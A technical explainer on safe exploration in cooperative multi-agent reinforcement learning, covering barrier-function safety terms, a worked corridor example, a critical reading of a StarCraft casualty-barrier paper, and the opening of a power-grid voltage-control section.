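# Safe exploration in multi-agent reinforcement learning: barrier and safety terms in the training loss

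## Exploration, teams and barrier functions: the background

Reinforcement learning builds controllers by trial and error. An agent, which may be a robot, a vehicle or a unit in a computer game, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and then receives a number called the reward and observes the next state. Over many thousands of repetitions, it adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Safe exploration in multi-agent reinforcement learning is the problem of letting several such agents learn at the same time without causing unacceptable harm during training. One family of methods adds a safety term to the training objective that penalises lost agents, shrinking distances or broken safety conditions.

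An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. A neural network usually holds the policy, or holds an estimate of how good each action is. Training changes the network's parameters so as to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the network still is from what the designer wants. A common loss compares two estimates of one quantity. The network predicts Q(s, a), the total future reward that follows action a in state s. One step later better information is at hand: the reward r that arrived, and the network's best prediction for the next state s′. The loss is the squared difference:

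loss = [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]²

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available to the agent in s′, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Policy-gradient methods instead shift the policy directly in the direction that raises the expected total reward.

An agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest never finds out about better ones, so it has to explore. The simplest method, epsilon-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability ε and the highest-rated action otherwise. By exploring, the agent gives up some reward now in the hope of more later. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024) point out in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* that the agent may also take unsafe actions while it explores.

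### Safe exploration as a safety problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) listed safe exploration as one of five practical research problems. A bad experiment in an Atari game can at worst lower the score, but a robot helicopter can crash, and an agent can trap itself in a state it cannot leave. Epsilon-greedy explores by choosing actions at random, without trying to avoid such outcomes. More sophisticated exploration, which follows one coherent plan for a long time, could do even more damage if the plan is bad.

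Engineers often avoid the problem with a hand-written override, such as a routine that makes a helicopter climb when it gets too close to the ground. This works when few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance, but an agent that runs a power grid can fail in too many ways to list. Simulation also helps, though according to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary.

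Reinforcement-learning researchers were studying safe exploration, under that name, before AI-safety researchers took up the topic. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, cites a 2014 paper by Pecka and Svoboda for the name. The 2016 list cites two existing reviews and describes the problem as arguably the most studied of those it covers. *AI Safety Gridworlds* also gives the definition that is useful here, which is that agents should respect safety constraints both in normal operation and during the initial learning period.

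One remedy in the 2016 list is bounded exploration. If the designer knows a region where even the worst action does little harm, the agent may explore freely there. For example, a quadcopter can explore high above the ground, because someone has time to rescue it. Barrier functions, described below, are a way to define the region's boundary and keep the agent from approaching it too fast.

### Teams that learn at the same time

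In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, all agents share one reward. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes the standard model. At each step, every agent chooses an action based on its own past observations and actions. Together, these actions determine the next state, what each agent observes and the team's reward. A solution is a set of local policies, one per agent.

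A single central controller could choose all the actions together, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have nearly ten million (5¹⁰) joint actions. The usual compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm may use any information, including the true state and every agent's observations and policy. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own observations.

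Amato divides most such methods into two families. Value factorisation learns one Q-value for the team and builds it from individual ones. VDN adds the individual values, while QMIX combines them with a function that rises whenever an individual value rises. In both, each agent's highest-valued action is also its part of the best joint action. The other family trains a central critic, which estimates the team's expected return using every agent's information, and uses it to update policies that rely only on local information. MADDPG and MAPPO are well-known examples.

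To any one agent in a learning team, its teammates are part of the environment, and their changing behaviour makes that environment non-stationary. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) calls this the "moving target problem", because the agent has to adapt to joint behaviour that is itself still adapting, whereas a single agent in a fixed world only has to settle on one optimal strategy. Convergence proofs for single-agent algorithms assume that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and the agent's own action. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that simultaneous learning breaks this assumption, so agents that ignore each other may never converge, although they often do well enough in practice. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) restates the problem in a way that matters for safety, noting that the best action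 for the same observed state varies over time.

A manoeuvre that was harmless beside a stationary partner can cause a collision once the partner has learned to move. The risk also grows with the number of agents. If each of ten agents independently takes a random action in 10% of steps, at least one acts randomly in about 65% of steps (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Early in training, nearly all agents act at random nearly all the time, and whether an action is safe depends on what the others happen to do in the same step.

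Some methods for improving coordination may make this worse. Distributed Q-learning, which Amato describes among the older algorithms, raises its estimate when an outcome is better than expected but leaves it unchanged when the outcome is worse. The reasoning is that a teammate's mistake probably caused the bad outcome, and that such mistakes will stop. Hysteretic Q-learning is a milder version that lowers the estimate after a worse outcome, but with a smaller learning rate. Either kind of learner would discount a crash caused by a partner's random move.

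### The barrier function and the barrier condition

A barrier function h assigns each state a number that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. For two robots, h could be the distance between them minus the smallest distance the designer will accept. The safe set consists of all states with h ≥ 0.

One could demand that h never shrink. Guerrier and colleagues reject that as too restrictive, since a robot that may never reduce its safety margin can hardly carry out a task. The usual condition lets h shrink, but more slowly as it gets smaller. In continuous time it limits the rate of change of h to at least −α(h), where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. If α(h) is simply a·h and time advances in short steps of length Δ, the same idea becomes a rule for each step, with λ = a·Δ:

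h(next) ≥ (1 − λ) · h(now), with 0 < λ ≤ 1

The fraction λ sets how quickly the system may approach the edge of the safe set. At λ = 1, the rule only requires that the next state be safe. At λ = 0.2, an agent may use up at most a fifth of its remaining margin in any step. If the system starts outside the safe set, the rule also requires it to move back toward safety. For example, with λ = 0.2 and h = −0.5, the next value must be at least −0.4.

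The proof that the condition keeps a safe state safe takes two lines.

1. If h(now) ≥ 0, then (1 − λ)·h(now) ≥ 0, because λ ≤ 1; hence h(next) ≥ 0.
2. Repeating the step t times gives h(t) ≥ (1 − λ)ᵗ · h(0) ≥ 0, so the state never leaves the safe set.

Control engineers call a set with this property forward invariant. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the continuous-time theorem, which also assumes that the controller does not jump abruptly as the state changes and that h has a non-zero slope along the edge of the safe set.

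Both versions assume that every step satisfies the condition, but a formula for h does not guarantee that the agents can satisfy it, since their motors, for example, have limits. A function that correctly separates safe from unsafe states is a candidate barrier. It is valid only if some permitted action satisfies the condition in every state where the condition has to hold.

Collision avoidance shows the difference. Suppose a robot approaches an obstacle at 1 m/s, can brake at 1 m/s², and has 0.3 m left before the minimum distance. A barrier made of distance alone has the value 0.3, which looks safe. But the robot needs 0.5 m to stop, so it will cross the line whatever it does. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Decentralized Multiple Control Barrier Functions*, put braking into the formula:

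h = √(2 · a · d) − v

Here d is the distance left, v the closing speed and a the greatest possible deceleration. For the robot above, h is √0.6 − 1, about −0.23, so the formula marks the state as unsafe, while distance alone does not. The method then uses 1/h, which grows without limit as the agents near the edge, instead of h.

The result changes if the obstacle is replaced by a second robot that can brake just as hard, with the closing speed still at 1 m/s. For cooperating agents, Cai and colleagues add the two decelerations, so a = 2 and h is √1.2 − 1, about +0.10. The same gap at the same speed is safe if both robots brake and unsafe if only one does. Whether a barrier is valid in a team can therefore depend on an assumption about the partner, which acts at random early in training.

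Finding valid barriers is hard in general. Garg and colleagues report that designing them by hand requires expert knowledge and that it is hard to account for limits on the motors, so a controller can reach a state where no action is permitted. If a neural network learns the barrier instead, checking that the condition holds everywhere is difficult and perhaps impossible.

### Where safety can enter the training

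A barrier, or any other safety signal, can act on a learning team at four points.

| Route | What the designer adds | What happens to an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Loss term | w · max(0, (1 − λ)·h(now) − h(next)), added to the loss | The agents execute it; the next update makes it less likely |
| Reward penalty | A deduction from the reward, for example for each collision or for small distances | The agents execute it; they learn to avoid it if the penalty outweighs the gain |
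| Limit with a multiplier | A cap on the expected total cost, with a penalty weight that the algorithm adjusts | The agents execute it; the weight rises while the cost exceeds the cap |
| Safety filter | A component between the policy and the motors | The filter replaces it with a nearby safe action |

The expression in the first row is the barrier violation multiplied by the penalty weight w. It is zero whenever the condition holds, so a team that keeps its distance is not penalized. The loss term and the reward penalty look alike and are equivalent in simple cases, but they affect the policy differently. Agents have to incur a reward penalty before their value estimates can spread it back to the actions that led to it. A loss term acts directly on the network's parameters. If the designer also has a differentiable model of how the agents move, training can compute which change in the action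 would have reduced the violation.

The first three routes only discourage unsafe actions. Agents receive the penalty after they have acted, and it doesn't change their behaviour until the first updates. Cai and colleagues object that neither reward shaping nor constrained optimisation guarantees safety during the initial learning. Amato points out that a cap on expected cost bounds only an average, so individual violations remain possible even when the policy meets the cap.

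Unlike reward penalties and constrained learning, a safety filter prevents unsafe actions. At every step, a typical filter solves a small optimisation problem to find, among the actions that satisfy the barrier condition, the one closest to what the policy proposed. Because the designer builds the filter before training begins, it can cover both training and deployment. Garg and colleagues accordingly credit filters with safety guarantees in theory and in practice, constrained learning with guarantees in theory only, and reward penalties with neither. The filter's requirements include a model of the agents' dynamics and a valid barrier, and it also affects what the agents learn.

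Safety penalties are easy to add and need no model, and Garg and colleagues find them more widely used than methods that treat safety as an explicit constraint. In theory, the optimal policy satisfies the constraints for some finite penalty. But training may not reach that policy, and too large a penalty often hurts performance because it makes the reward vary more from one trial to the next, which gives the learner a noisier signal. The chapter on safety in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers multipliers, shields and barrier filters. For its drone and network applications, it treats safety as a design requirement rather than an optional penalty.

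### Four outcomes to keep apart

Training-time risk is the harm that occurs while the agents learn, such as the total number of collisions during training. Deployment risk is the harm done by the finished policy. A safety term can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a penalty may produce a careful policy after thousands of crashes, while a filter may prevent every crash in training but leave a policy that is dangerous without it.

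Most centralised training takes place in a simulator, where a crash wastes only computing time. Risk during training still matters there because it indicates how the same method would behave on real machines. Guerrier and colleagues give two reasons to expect that the method will have to run on real machines: simulators never match reality exactly, and an agent in a changing environment must keep learning, and therefore exploring, after its release.

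Convergence means how fast and how steadily training reaches its final level of performance, and what that level is. Task success means that the agents do their job, such as every robot reaching its goal. Two robots that never move have no collisions and their training converges at once, but they fail the task. Deadlock, where agents get stuck before reaching their goals, is a realistic version of this failure. In one collision-avoidance system that Garg and colleagues review, every agent reached its goal when there were fewer than three, but about 1.6% of runs with ten agents ended in deadlock. With eight agents, the same system also broke its safety limits more than 3% of the time.

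### Two robots in a corridor

An invented example shows how a safety term behaves while both agents are still learning. Two robots face each other. The barrier h, the distance between them minus the minimum allowed distance, is 1.0 m. With λ = 0.2, the condition requires h to be at least 0.8 m after the next step. Each robot can wait or advance 0.15 m, and the team earns a reward of 1 for each metre that either robot covers.

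If one robot advances, h falls to 0.85, which the condition allows. If both advance, h falls to 0.70, a barrier violation of 0.10. Waiting is always possible and always satisfies the condition, so the barrier is valid.

Now take the view of one robot whose partner advances with probability p. Advancing earns the team an extra 0.15. It also causes a violation whenever the partner advances too, which costs 0.1·w. The advantage of advancing over waiting is therefore

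0.15 − 0.1 · w · p

and it vanishes at w = 1.5/p. Against a partner that always advances, the break-even weight is 1.5. Against a partner that tosses a coin it is 3, because half of the reckless advances go unpunished.

With w = 1, the robots advance together whatever p is and incur the penalty repeatedly, so the risk remains even though the loss includes a safety term. A weight of 2 is more misleading. It would deter a robot whose partner always advances, but at p = 0.5 advancing is still better by 0.05. In the early phase, when both robots act at random and violate the condition in a quarter of all steps, the penalty therefore pushes neither robot to hold back, and it starts to work only after the partner has become predictable.

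A designer who wants caution from the start will choose a large weight. With w = 10 the advantage becomes 0.15 − p, and a robot waits as long as its partner advances more than 15% of the time. Beside a random partner, advancing loses 0.35 on average, so the robot learns to stand still. It learns this from an untrained partner, and gives up a move that would be safe and useful beside a partner that waits. The signal is also noisier, because an advance brings either +0.15 or −0.85, compared with +0.15 or −0.05 at w = 2. A strong safety term can slow learning in these ways. Amato cites work by Aydeniz and colleagues that observed more generally that constraints suppress the exploration a team needs to discover coordinated behaviour, and that added a bonus for visiting new observations to compensate.

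No value of w determines which robot should go first. With w = 10 the team has two equally good plans, in which one robot advances and the other waits, and each plan earns 0.15 per step while the gap is wide enough. If the robots run identical policies and cannot tell their roles apart, they can only choose at random. Suppose each advances independently with probability q. The team then expects to earn 0.3·q − q² per step, which peaks at 0.0225 when q = 0.15. That is 15% of what either plan would earn, and the robots still break the condition in about 2% of steps. Amato notes more generally that when several joint policies are optimal, agents that know only their own values may each follow their part of a different one.

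The question also arises with safety filters, in another form. The barrier condition allows the pair to close the gap by 0.20 m in this step. If the robots can also take shorter steps, a central filter that receives both proposals will cut each from 0.15 m to 0.10 m. Separate filters have to assume something about the other robot's motion. Garg and colleagues list assumptions in use, from a partner that keeps its velocity to one that chases the robot. If each filter assumes the other robot will stand still, both allow the full 0.15 m, and the total of 0.30 m violates the condition. If each assumes the other robot will advance the full 0.15 m, both robots may move only 0.05 m, and half of the permitted distance goes unused.

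## Counting lost teammates in StarCraft

Many team tasks have no measurable safety distance like the one between the robots in the corridor, but lost agents are usually easy to count. *Tackling Uncertainties in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Integration of Agent Termination Dynamics* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) builds a safety term from this count. Its main test is a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each learning agent controls one unit, and the game's built-in rules control the enemy units. A battle ends when one side has no units left or when time runs out, and a timeout counts as a loss for the learning agents.

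The term rests on the idea that a team cannot win if it keeps losing members, so the casualty count helps predict the result before the battle ends. Hazra and colleagues want this information mainly for the early phase of training. They start from distributional methods, in which the network learns a distribution of possible returns for each action instead of only the expected value Q, and the agent picks the action with the highest mean. An untrained network gets these distributions wrong, but a count of dead units is correct from the first battle. They say they wanted to see what happens when casualties enter the optimisation as an implicit constraint, not to propose a new method for constrained learning.

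### A barrier made of deaths

The barrier adds up deaths in the same way that a value function adds up rewards:

B(s) = agents dead at s + γ_B · B(next)

The discount γ_B, between 0 and 1, makes later deaths count for less. B estimates how vulnerable the team is under its current policy. A distance barrier depends only on the present state, but B depends on how the battle continues, so training has to compute it backwards from the end of a recorded battle. The method uses battles fought with the current policy for this term, because a battle fought with an older policy would show how vulnerable the team was under that policy.

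The sign is the reverse of the one used so far: a state is safe when B is zero or negative and unsafe when B is positive, so h = −B. The barrier condition becomes B(next) ≤ (1 − λ_B)·B(s), which means that the team's vulnerability has to shrink by at least the fraction λ_B in every step. The safety term is the average violation over the states of a battle:

L_B = average of max( B(next) − (1 − λ_B)·B(s), 0 )

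The whole team shares one such term. Hazra and colleagues considered a separate term for each agent but give two reasons against it. First, an agent dies at most once in a battle, so averaging over a long battle would leave its network little to learn from. Second, it is unrealistic to blame an agent's death on its own policy, since a marine may die because its neighbour failed to shoot. However, the team-wide term does not show which agent made the mistake, so this has to be worked out during training, as it already is for the shared reward.

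### One battle, counted two ways

"Agents dead at s" can mean all units dead so far or only those that die at that moment. In an example battle with five recorded states, one unit dies at the third state and another at the fifth, where the battle ends. The table uses γ_B = 0.5, as in the experiments, and λ_B = 0.1, an illustrative value because the paper gives none.

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
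|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All deaths so far** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Violation on the next step | 0.55 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | – |
| **New deaths only** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.63 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Violation on the next step | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.55 | – |

We calculate B from right to left. With the cumulative count, B is 2 at the last state, 1 + 0.5·2 = 2 at the fourth, and so on back to 0.5 at the first. The violation on the first step is then 1 − 0.9·0.5 = 0.55. Averaged over the five states, the loss is 0.41 with the cumulative count and 0.32 with new deaths only.

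The larger difference is when the violations occur. With the cumulative count, the step from the third state to the fourth adds a violation of 0.2 although no unit dies in it. Dead units keep counting, so if the battle went on for a long time with two units dead and no further losses, B would settle at 4 and every step would add a violation of 0.4. The survivors can't prevent this, so they learn nothing from the extra loss. Counting only new deaths makes B drop to zero after the last death, and the violations stop.

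Counting only new deaths also puts the penalty in a useful place. When nobody dies at the current state, B(s) equals γ_B·B(next), and the violation simplifies to

[1 − (1 − λ_B)·γ_B] · B(next)

or 0.55·B(next) with the values above. If the next death is still several steps away, the violation doubles with each step toward it. The penalty is thus largest just before a death, when a different action might still have prevented it. The one zero in the bottom row is the step right after the first death, because B has just fallen. A team can thus satisfy the condition in the moment after losing a unit and violate it in all the quiet steps before.

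### The threshold

The training algorithm adds up the agent terminations over a trajectory and computes the barrier loss only if the sum exceeds a threshold ω. With ω = 0, the loss would penalize a team for any casualty, even in battles that cannot be won without losses, and Hazra and colleagues expect this to pull the policy away from the best one. They therefore set ω to a positive number that depends on the team size n, such as n − 1.

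If the sum counts each death once, it is at most n and exceeds n − 1 only when the whole team dies. A team of five marines that wins with one survivor would incur no penalty, and a team that loses all five would incur it in addition to its defeat. This fits the paper's definition of a safe trajectory as one that reaches the goal with some agents still alive, which in StarCraft is a victory. The term then repeats the information that the team lost and adds only the timing of the deaths.

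A cumulative count gives a very different algorithm. One marine that stays dead for five steps adds five to the sum, which exceeds the threshold of four, so the term would be active in nearly every battle, including most victories.

The wording of the barrier formula suggests the cumulative count, while the description of the sum and the example n − 1 suggest that each death counts once. In a second set of experiments, with ten simulated cars, a training episode ends as soon as more than half of the cars have crashed or left the road. If each loss counts once, the sum will normally stop at six and never exceed nine, so the safety term would do nothing with the threshold ω = n − 1. The driving experiments must have used either a lower threshold or the cumulative count, but the list of training settings does not include ω. Anyone reproducing the method has to choose how to count losses, and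 that choice changes the method itself.

The algorithm may also compare ω with an average over several battles, since its notation attaches the sum to the current policy and not to a single battle. Training uses batches of eight battles, so for five marines, an average above four means that the team lost more than 32 of its 40 units. That happens when the team loses almost every battle, as an untrained team does. This reading would suit the stated purpose well, because the term would switch off as the team improved.

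### A penalty in the form of a barrier

B is not a valid barrier in the sense of the previous section. It is a sum of counts, so it is never negative, and a state is safe only if B is zero, which requires that no unit dies in the rest of the battle. Against a larger enemy force, almost every battle therefore begins in an unsafe state, and the proof that a safe state stays safe does not apply. Only the requirement to move back toward safety remains, and with the cumulative count it cannot be met while the battle continues, because dead units do not return.

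The definition that Hazra and colleagues quote requires B to be zero or less at the start, but they enforce only the requirement that B shrink. L_B is therefore best understood as a penalty on predicted deaths that has the form of a barrier condition without its guarantee.

The casualty count also cannot train the network directly. Training lowers a loss by following its gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each network parameter changed slightly. The count comes from the game, which cannot be differentiated with respect to those parameters, so inserting recorded counts into L_B makes it a constant with a gradient of zero.

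Two standard techniques would close the gap. A policy-gradient algorithm multiplies each violation by the gradient of the log-probability of the actions that preceded it, which makes those actions less likely. Alternatively, the network can learn to predict B from observations and actions, and training can differentiate the prediction. Hazra and colleagues assume a policy gradient in their theory and remark in the appendix that temporal-difference errors, the kind of error in the loss for Q, could serve to learn the constraint. In their experiments, however, the agents choose actions by their estimated values, with epsilon-greedy exploration. Hazra and colleagues state that they backpropagate both losses, but they give no formula that connects the count to the value network, which would also determine which actions are blamed for a death.

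### Combining the safety gradient with the task gradient

Suppose now that both gradients are available, g_Q for the task loss and g_B for the barrier loss. If the angle between them is at most 90 degrees, the algorithm takes half of each and adds them. At a larger angle, a step that follows one gradient makes the other loss worse. The algorithm then uses PCGrad, a procedure from multi-task learning, which removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

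g_Q⁺ = g_Q − (g_Q · g_B / |g_B|²) · g_B

g_B⁺ = g_B − (g_B · g_Q / |g_Q|²) · g_Q

It then adds half of each corrected gradient.

For a network with only two parameters, suppose the task gradient is g_Q = (4, 0) and the barrier gradient is g_B = (−1, 1). Their dot product is −4, so they conflict. For a small step of size α, the drop in a loss is α times the dot product of the update and that loss's own gradient. The plain average of the two gradients is (1.5, 0.5), which lowers the task loss by 6α and raises the barrier loss by α. The corrected gradients are (2, 2) and (0, 1), and their average is (1, 1.5). This update lowers the task loss by 4α, a third less than the plain average does, but it also lowers the barrier loss by 0.5α.

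By the same formulas, each loss falls at ½ sin²θ times the rate it would have on its own, where θ is the angle between the gradients. In the example, θ is 135 degrees and sin²θ is one half. At 170 degrees sin²θ is about 3%, and at 180 degrees the update is zero. So the projection finds a compromise when the safety and task gradients partly conflict, but training stalls when they point in opposite directions. Hazra and colleagues justify the projection by arguing that it yields a larger update than the plain average. That is true in this example but not in general, as the 180-degree case shows.

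The two gradients can also have unequal influence when each gets half the weight. If the barrier gradient is ten times as long as the task gradient, it will dominate the sum when the two point in similar directions. Its length depends on λ_B, γ_B and the number of agents, so these settings act as implicit penalty weights.

### Results in the battles

The main comparison covers eight StarCraft scenarios that the paper classes as hard or super-hard. The enemy has more units in most of them. For example, 5m_vs_6m sets five marines against six, and 3s_vs_5z sets three stalkers, which shoot from a distance, against five zealots, which have to come close to attack. The new method, DBF, adds the barrier loss to DMIX, the distributional version of QMIX. The paper compares DBF with DMIX and five other distributional methods. RMIX, RiskQ and QDIST account for risk when they evaluate actions, ResQ adds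 a correction to the team value, and a method labelled CBF corrects the agents' actions with a barrier learned by a separate network.

During training, Hazra and colleagues repeatedly tested each team and recorded the share of battles it won. They then counted in how many of these tests the win rate reached a given threshold:

| Method | Tests with at least 60% wins | Tests with at least 90% wins |
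|---|---|---|
| DBF | 33.8% | 26.0% |
| RiskQ | 24.5% | 11.5% |
| DMIX | 22.0% | 11.8% |
| QDIST | 22.0% | 11.7% |
| ResQ | 19.3% | 10.3% |
| CBF | 15.0% | 13.2% |
| RMIX | 9.0% | 4.0% |

The measure mixes learning speed with final performance because the tests are spread throughout training. A team that reaches a 60% win rate halfway through and stays there scores 50%, as does a team that reaches 60% from the start but only in every second test. It is a reasonable measure of convergence, and DBF clearly leads on it, reaching a 90% win rate more than twice as often as DMIX.

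The barrier loss may not account for all of DBF's improvement over DMIX, because the two methods also differ in other ways. When DBF combines the agents' values, it separates the value of a situation from the advantage of each action. It also has an extra network component that uses the return distribution from the previous step to weight each part of an agent's observation.

A second experiment comes closer to isolating the safety term because it adds the barrier loss to ordinary QMIX, without the extra component. Hazra and colleagues tested this version, QBF, on four easier scenarios with evenly matched teams. QBF reached an 80% win rate in 86.7% of tests, compared with 82.7% for QMIX. It reached a 90% win rate in 78.7% of tests, compared with 69.3% for QMIX. VDN and QTRAN, two other value-factorisation methods, did worse than both. Hazra and colleagues call the improvement over QMIX marginal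 and take it as a sign that the extra component matters. But QMIX had little room to improve on these maps, so a useful safety term would also be expected to produce only a small gain.

The most direct evidence comes from varying the gradient weights. On 3s_vs_5z, the team reached 60% wins in 68% of tests with equal weights. That figure was 52% with a quarter of the weight on the task and three quarters on the barrier, 62% with those proportions reversed, and 0% with all the weight on the task. The rest of the architecture was evidently not enough to win on this map. On so_many_baneling, the team won many battles without any weight on the barrier, so the size of the effect depends on the map. The run with zero barrier weight may not be a pure control, because if the projection stayed on, the barrier gradient still removed the conflicting part of each task update.

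Hazra and colleagues also tried discounts γ_B of 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 on two maps and settled on 0.5. With that value, a death five steps ahead counts 3% as much as a death now, while at 0.99 it counts 95% as much. The better setting therefore attributes each death mainly to the last few steps before it. The comparison as a whole calls for some caution because the researchers tuned γ_B and the gradient weights on maps that include three of the eight in the main comparison. They also do not report how many independent training runs each curve represents.

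No experiment compares the barrier loss with simply deducting reward for each lost unit. The results support using casualties as a training signal, but they cannot show whether the barrier form adds any benefit.

### Casualties during training and after it

The abstract claims better results than the baselines in both safety and task completion. For StarCraft, however, the figures plot only win rates, not how many units a team lost during or after training.

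A team's win rate only loosely limits its average casualties. Suppose a team of five loses all its units in every defeat and between zero and four in every victory. At a win rate of 30%, it loses an average of 3.5 to 4.7 units per battle. At 60%, it loses 2.0 to 4.4. Because these ranges overlap, a team could double its win rate and still lose more units per battle than before. With ω = n − 1 and each death counted once, the safety term would not prevent this, because it is inactive in every victory.

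The claim that exploration is safer early in training also needs care. All agents explore with epsilon-greedy, and the share of random actions starts at 100% and falls to 5%, so the first battles are equally risky with and without the barrier loss. The safety term changes what the agents learn from these battles, and it can reduce risk during training only if they learn to survive sooner. DBF starts winning sooner on hard maps, so it may well lose fewer units over the whole of training. A running total of casualties would have shown whether it does.

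The driving experiments have the same limitation. They use MetaDrive, a simulator in which ten cars must get through a bottleneck, an intersection, a car park or a toll gate. Each car chooses among 25 combinations of steering and throttle, and a crash or a road exit removes it for good. Hazra and colleagues trained for 2,000 episodes, compared DBF with DMIX, QDIST and RiskQ, and reported strong average returns for DBF. They built the barrier from terminations rather than from MetaDrive's own cost function for unsafe driving, and the figure doesn't show crash counts.

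The return partly reflects safety here, because a test episode stops as soon as any car is out. A team that crashes early collects little reward, so a high return suggests that all ten cars stayed on the road for a while. The rule also favours a method that trains specifically against terminations. The return does not show how much of DBF's result comes from better driving and how much from a later first crash.

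### What the theorems cover

Hazra and colleagues add a convergence theorem and a bound on the probability of unsafe battles. The convergence theorem limits how far the team's expected return can be from the best possible one after T updates:

gap ≤ constant · √( |S|·|U| / ((1 − γ)³ · T) )

Here |S| is the number of states and |U| is the number of joint actions. Quadrupling the number of updates halves the bound. The theorem applies to a tabular policy, which stores a separate entry for every state and joint action, and it assumes that the underlying value estimates converge. The experiments use neural networks and continuous observations.

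The theorem does not show that the safety term makes learning faster, because the death count, γ_B and λ_B do not appear in its bound. In the proof, task updates and safety updates are separate steps, and more than half of the steps go to the task. This split makes the bound twice as large as it would be if every step served the task, which is, if anything, a reason to expect slower learning. The evidence for faster convergence is entirely experimental.

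The safety bound takes N sampled battles, lets the designer discard k of them, and puts a limit ε on the probability that a further battle is unsafe, meaning that it has more than ω casualties. The bound depends on a condition that sums binomial probabilities from 0 to k + m − 1, where m is the number of policy parameters. If N is no larger than k + m − 1, the sum covers every possible outcome and equals 1, so the condition cannot hold. The bound therefore needs at least as many battles as there are policy parameters and discarded battles combined.

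A recurrent layer of the size used in the experiments has about 25,000 parameters. If no battles are discarded, N must be at least roughly m/ε, so a limit of 5% would require about 500,000 battles for that layer alone. Hazra and colleagues assume that m is smaller than N and conclude that ε will be very small, but they report no value of ε for a trained team.

A finished policy can be checked with much less effort. If a team fights 300 new battles and none is unsafe, the probability of an unsafe battle is below about 1% with 95% confidence, regardless of the network's size. Either result would cover only the risk in deployment. With ω = n − 1 and each death counted once, it would show that the team rarely loses all its units, not that it loses few units.

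### Why a casualty signal can speed up learning

Safety terms often slow learning, as the large penalty weight did in the corridor. Here the safety term seems to speed it up, probably because survival and victory mostly require the same behaviour. A team of five that loses a marine at the start fights the rest of the battle with four fifths of its firepower. Actions that keep units alive, such as retreating when wounded or concentrating fire on one enemy, also help to win. The gradients of the safety and task terms then point in similar directions, so the safety term moves the network towards behaviour it would eventually have learned from the task alone.

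Counting deaths can guide learning earlier than counting victories because deaths are more frequent. An untrained team on a hard map loses almost every battle, so if it learned only from the final result, it would have almost nothing to compare. But the deaths come at different times and after different actions, and the barrier loss attributes each death to the steps just before it. The casualty count adds new information if the task reward covers only damage to the enemy and victory, but it is largely redundant if the reward already includes a deduction for each lost unit.

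The experiments fit this explanation, since the gain is large on maps where victories are rare and small on maps where QMIX already wins most battles. They do not prove it, because the extra network component was used only on the hard maps and could also explain the larger gain there. The threshold also matters. With each death counted once and ω = n − 1, the term is active in almost all early battles, when the team keeps dying to the last unit, but it gives no signal that losing one marine is better than losing three.

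### When losing a unit is the right move

The alignment fails when a team has to sacrifice a unit to win. In an invented example, three units face a stronger enemy. In one plan, a unit runs ahead as a decoy and dies at the next step. The other two then win 90% of battles, and in the remaining 10% both die 20 steps after the decision. In the cautious plan, all three stay together. They win half of the battles without losses, and in the other half all three die after 20 steps. The decoy plan wins more often and loses fewer units, an average of 1.2 per battle compared with 1.5.

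The barrier loss can still favour the cautious plan. With γ_B = 0.5 and λ_B = 0.1, counting only new deaths and applying no threshold, the expected violation at the moment of decision is about 0.55 for the decoy plan and 0.000002 for the cautious one. This is because the decoy's death is one step away, while the discount has shrunk the possible loss of the whole team to almost nothing. With γ_B = 0.99 the order reverses, with 0.127 for the decoy plan and 0.135 for the cautious one. A short horizon helps the team identify the mistake that led to a death, but it also makes an early sacrifice look worse than a likely defeat later.

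The numbers cover only the step at which the team decides. Over a whole battle, the violations before the later deaths also enter the loss, and the decoy plan would look better under an algorithm that attributed all of them to the original decision. The missing link between the count and the network therefore matters in practice here.

A threshold of n − 1 reduces the bias. The decoy plan then incurs the penalty only in the 10% of battles where all three units die, and its expected violation at decision time falls from 0.55 to about 0.055. However, the team can also lose two of its three units without penalty in any battle it wins, even when it could have saved them.

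## The shape of the penalty in power-grid voltage control

The StarCraft experiments changed the network architecture along with the safety term, so it is hard to tell how much the term contributed. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) made a narrower comparison in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks*, a benchmark for voltage control. They trained the same algorithms on the same electricity networks with three versions of the safety term. All three penalise the distance between a voltage and its target, but they differ in how the penalty grows with that distance.

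### The task

A distribution network carries electricity from the main grid to homes and businesses. Engineers call its nodes buses and express the voltage at each bus as a fraction of the nominal value, so the target is 1.0 per unit (p.u.), with a safe band from 0.95 to 1.05. Rooftop solar can push the voltage above this band around midday, and heavy demand can pull it below at night.

The agents are the inverters that connect the solar panels to the network. An inverter can inject or absorb reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Injecting it raises the nearby voltage, and absorbing it has the opposite effect. Every three minutes, each agent decides how much of its available reactive power to use, based on measurements from its own region.

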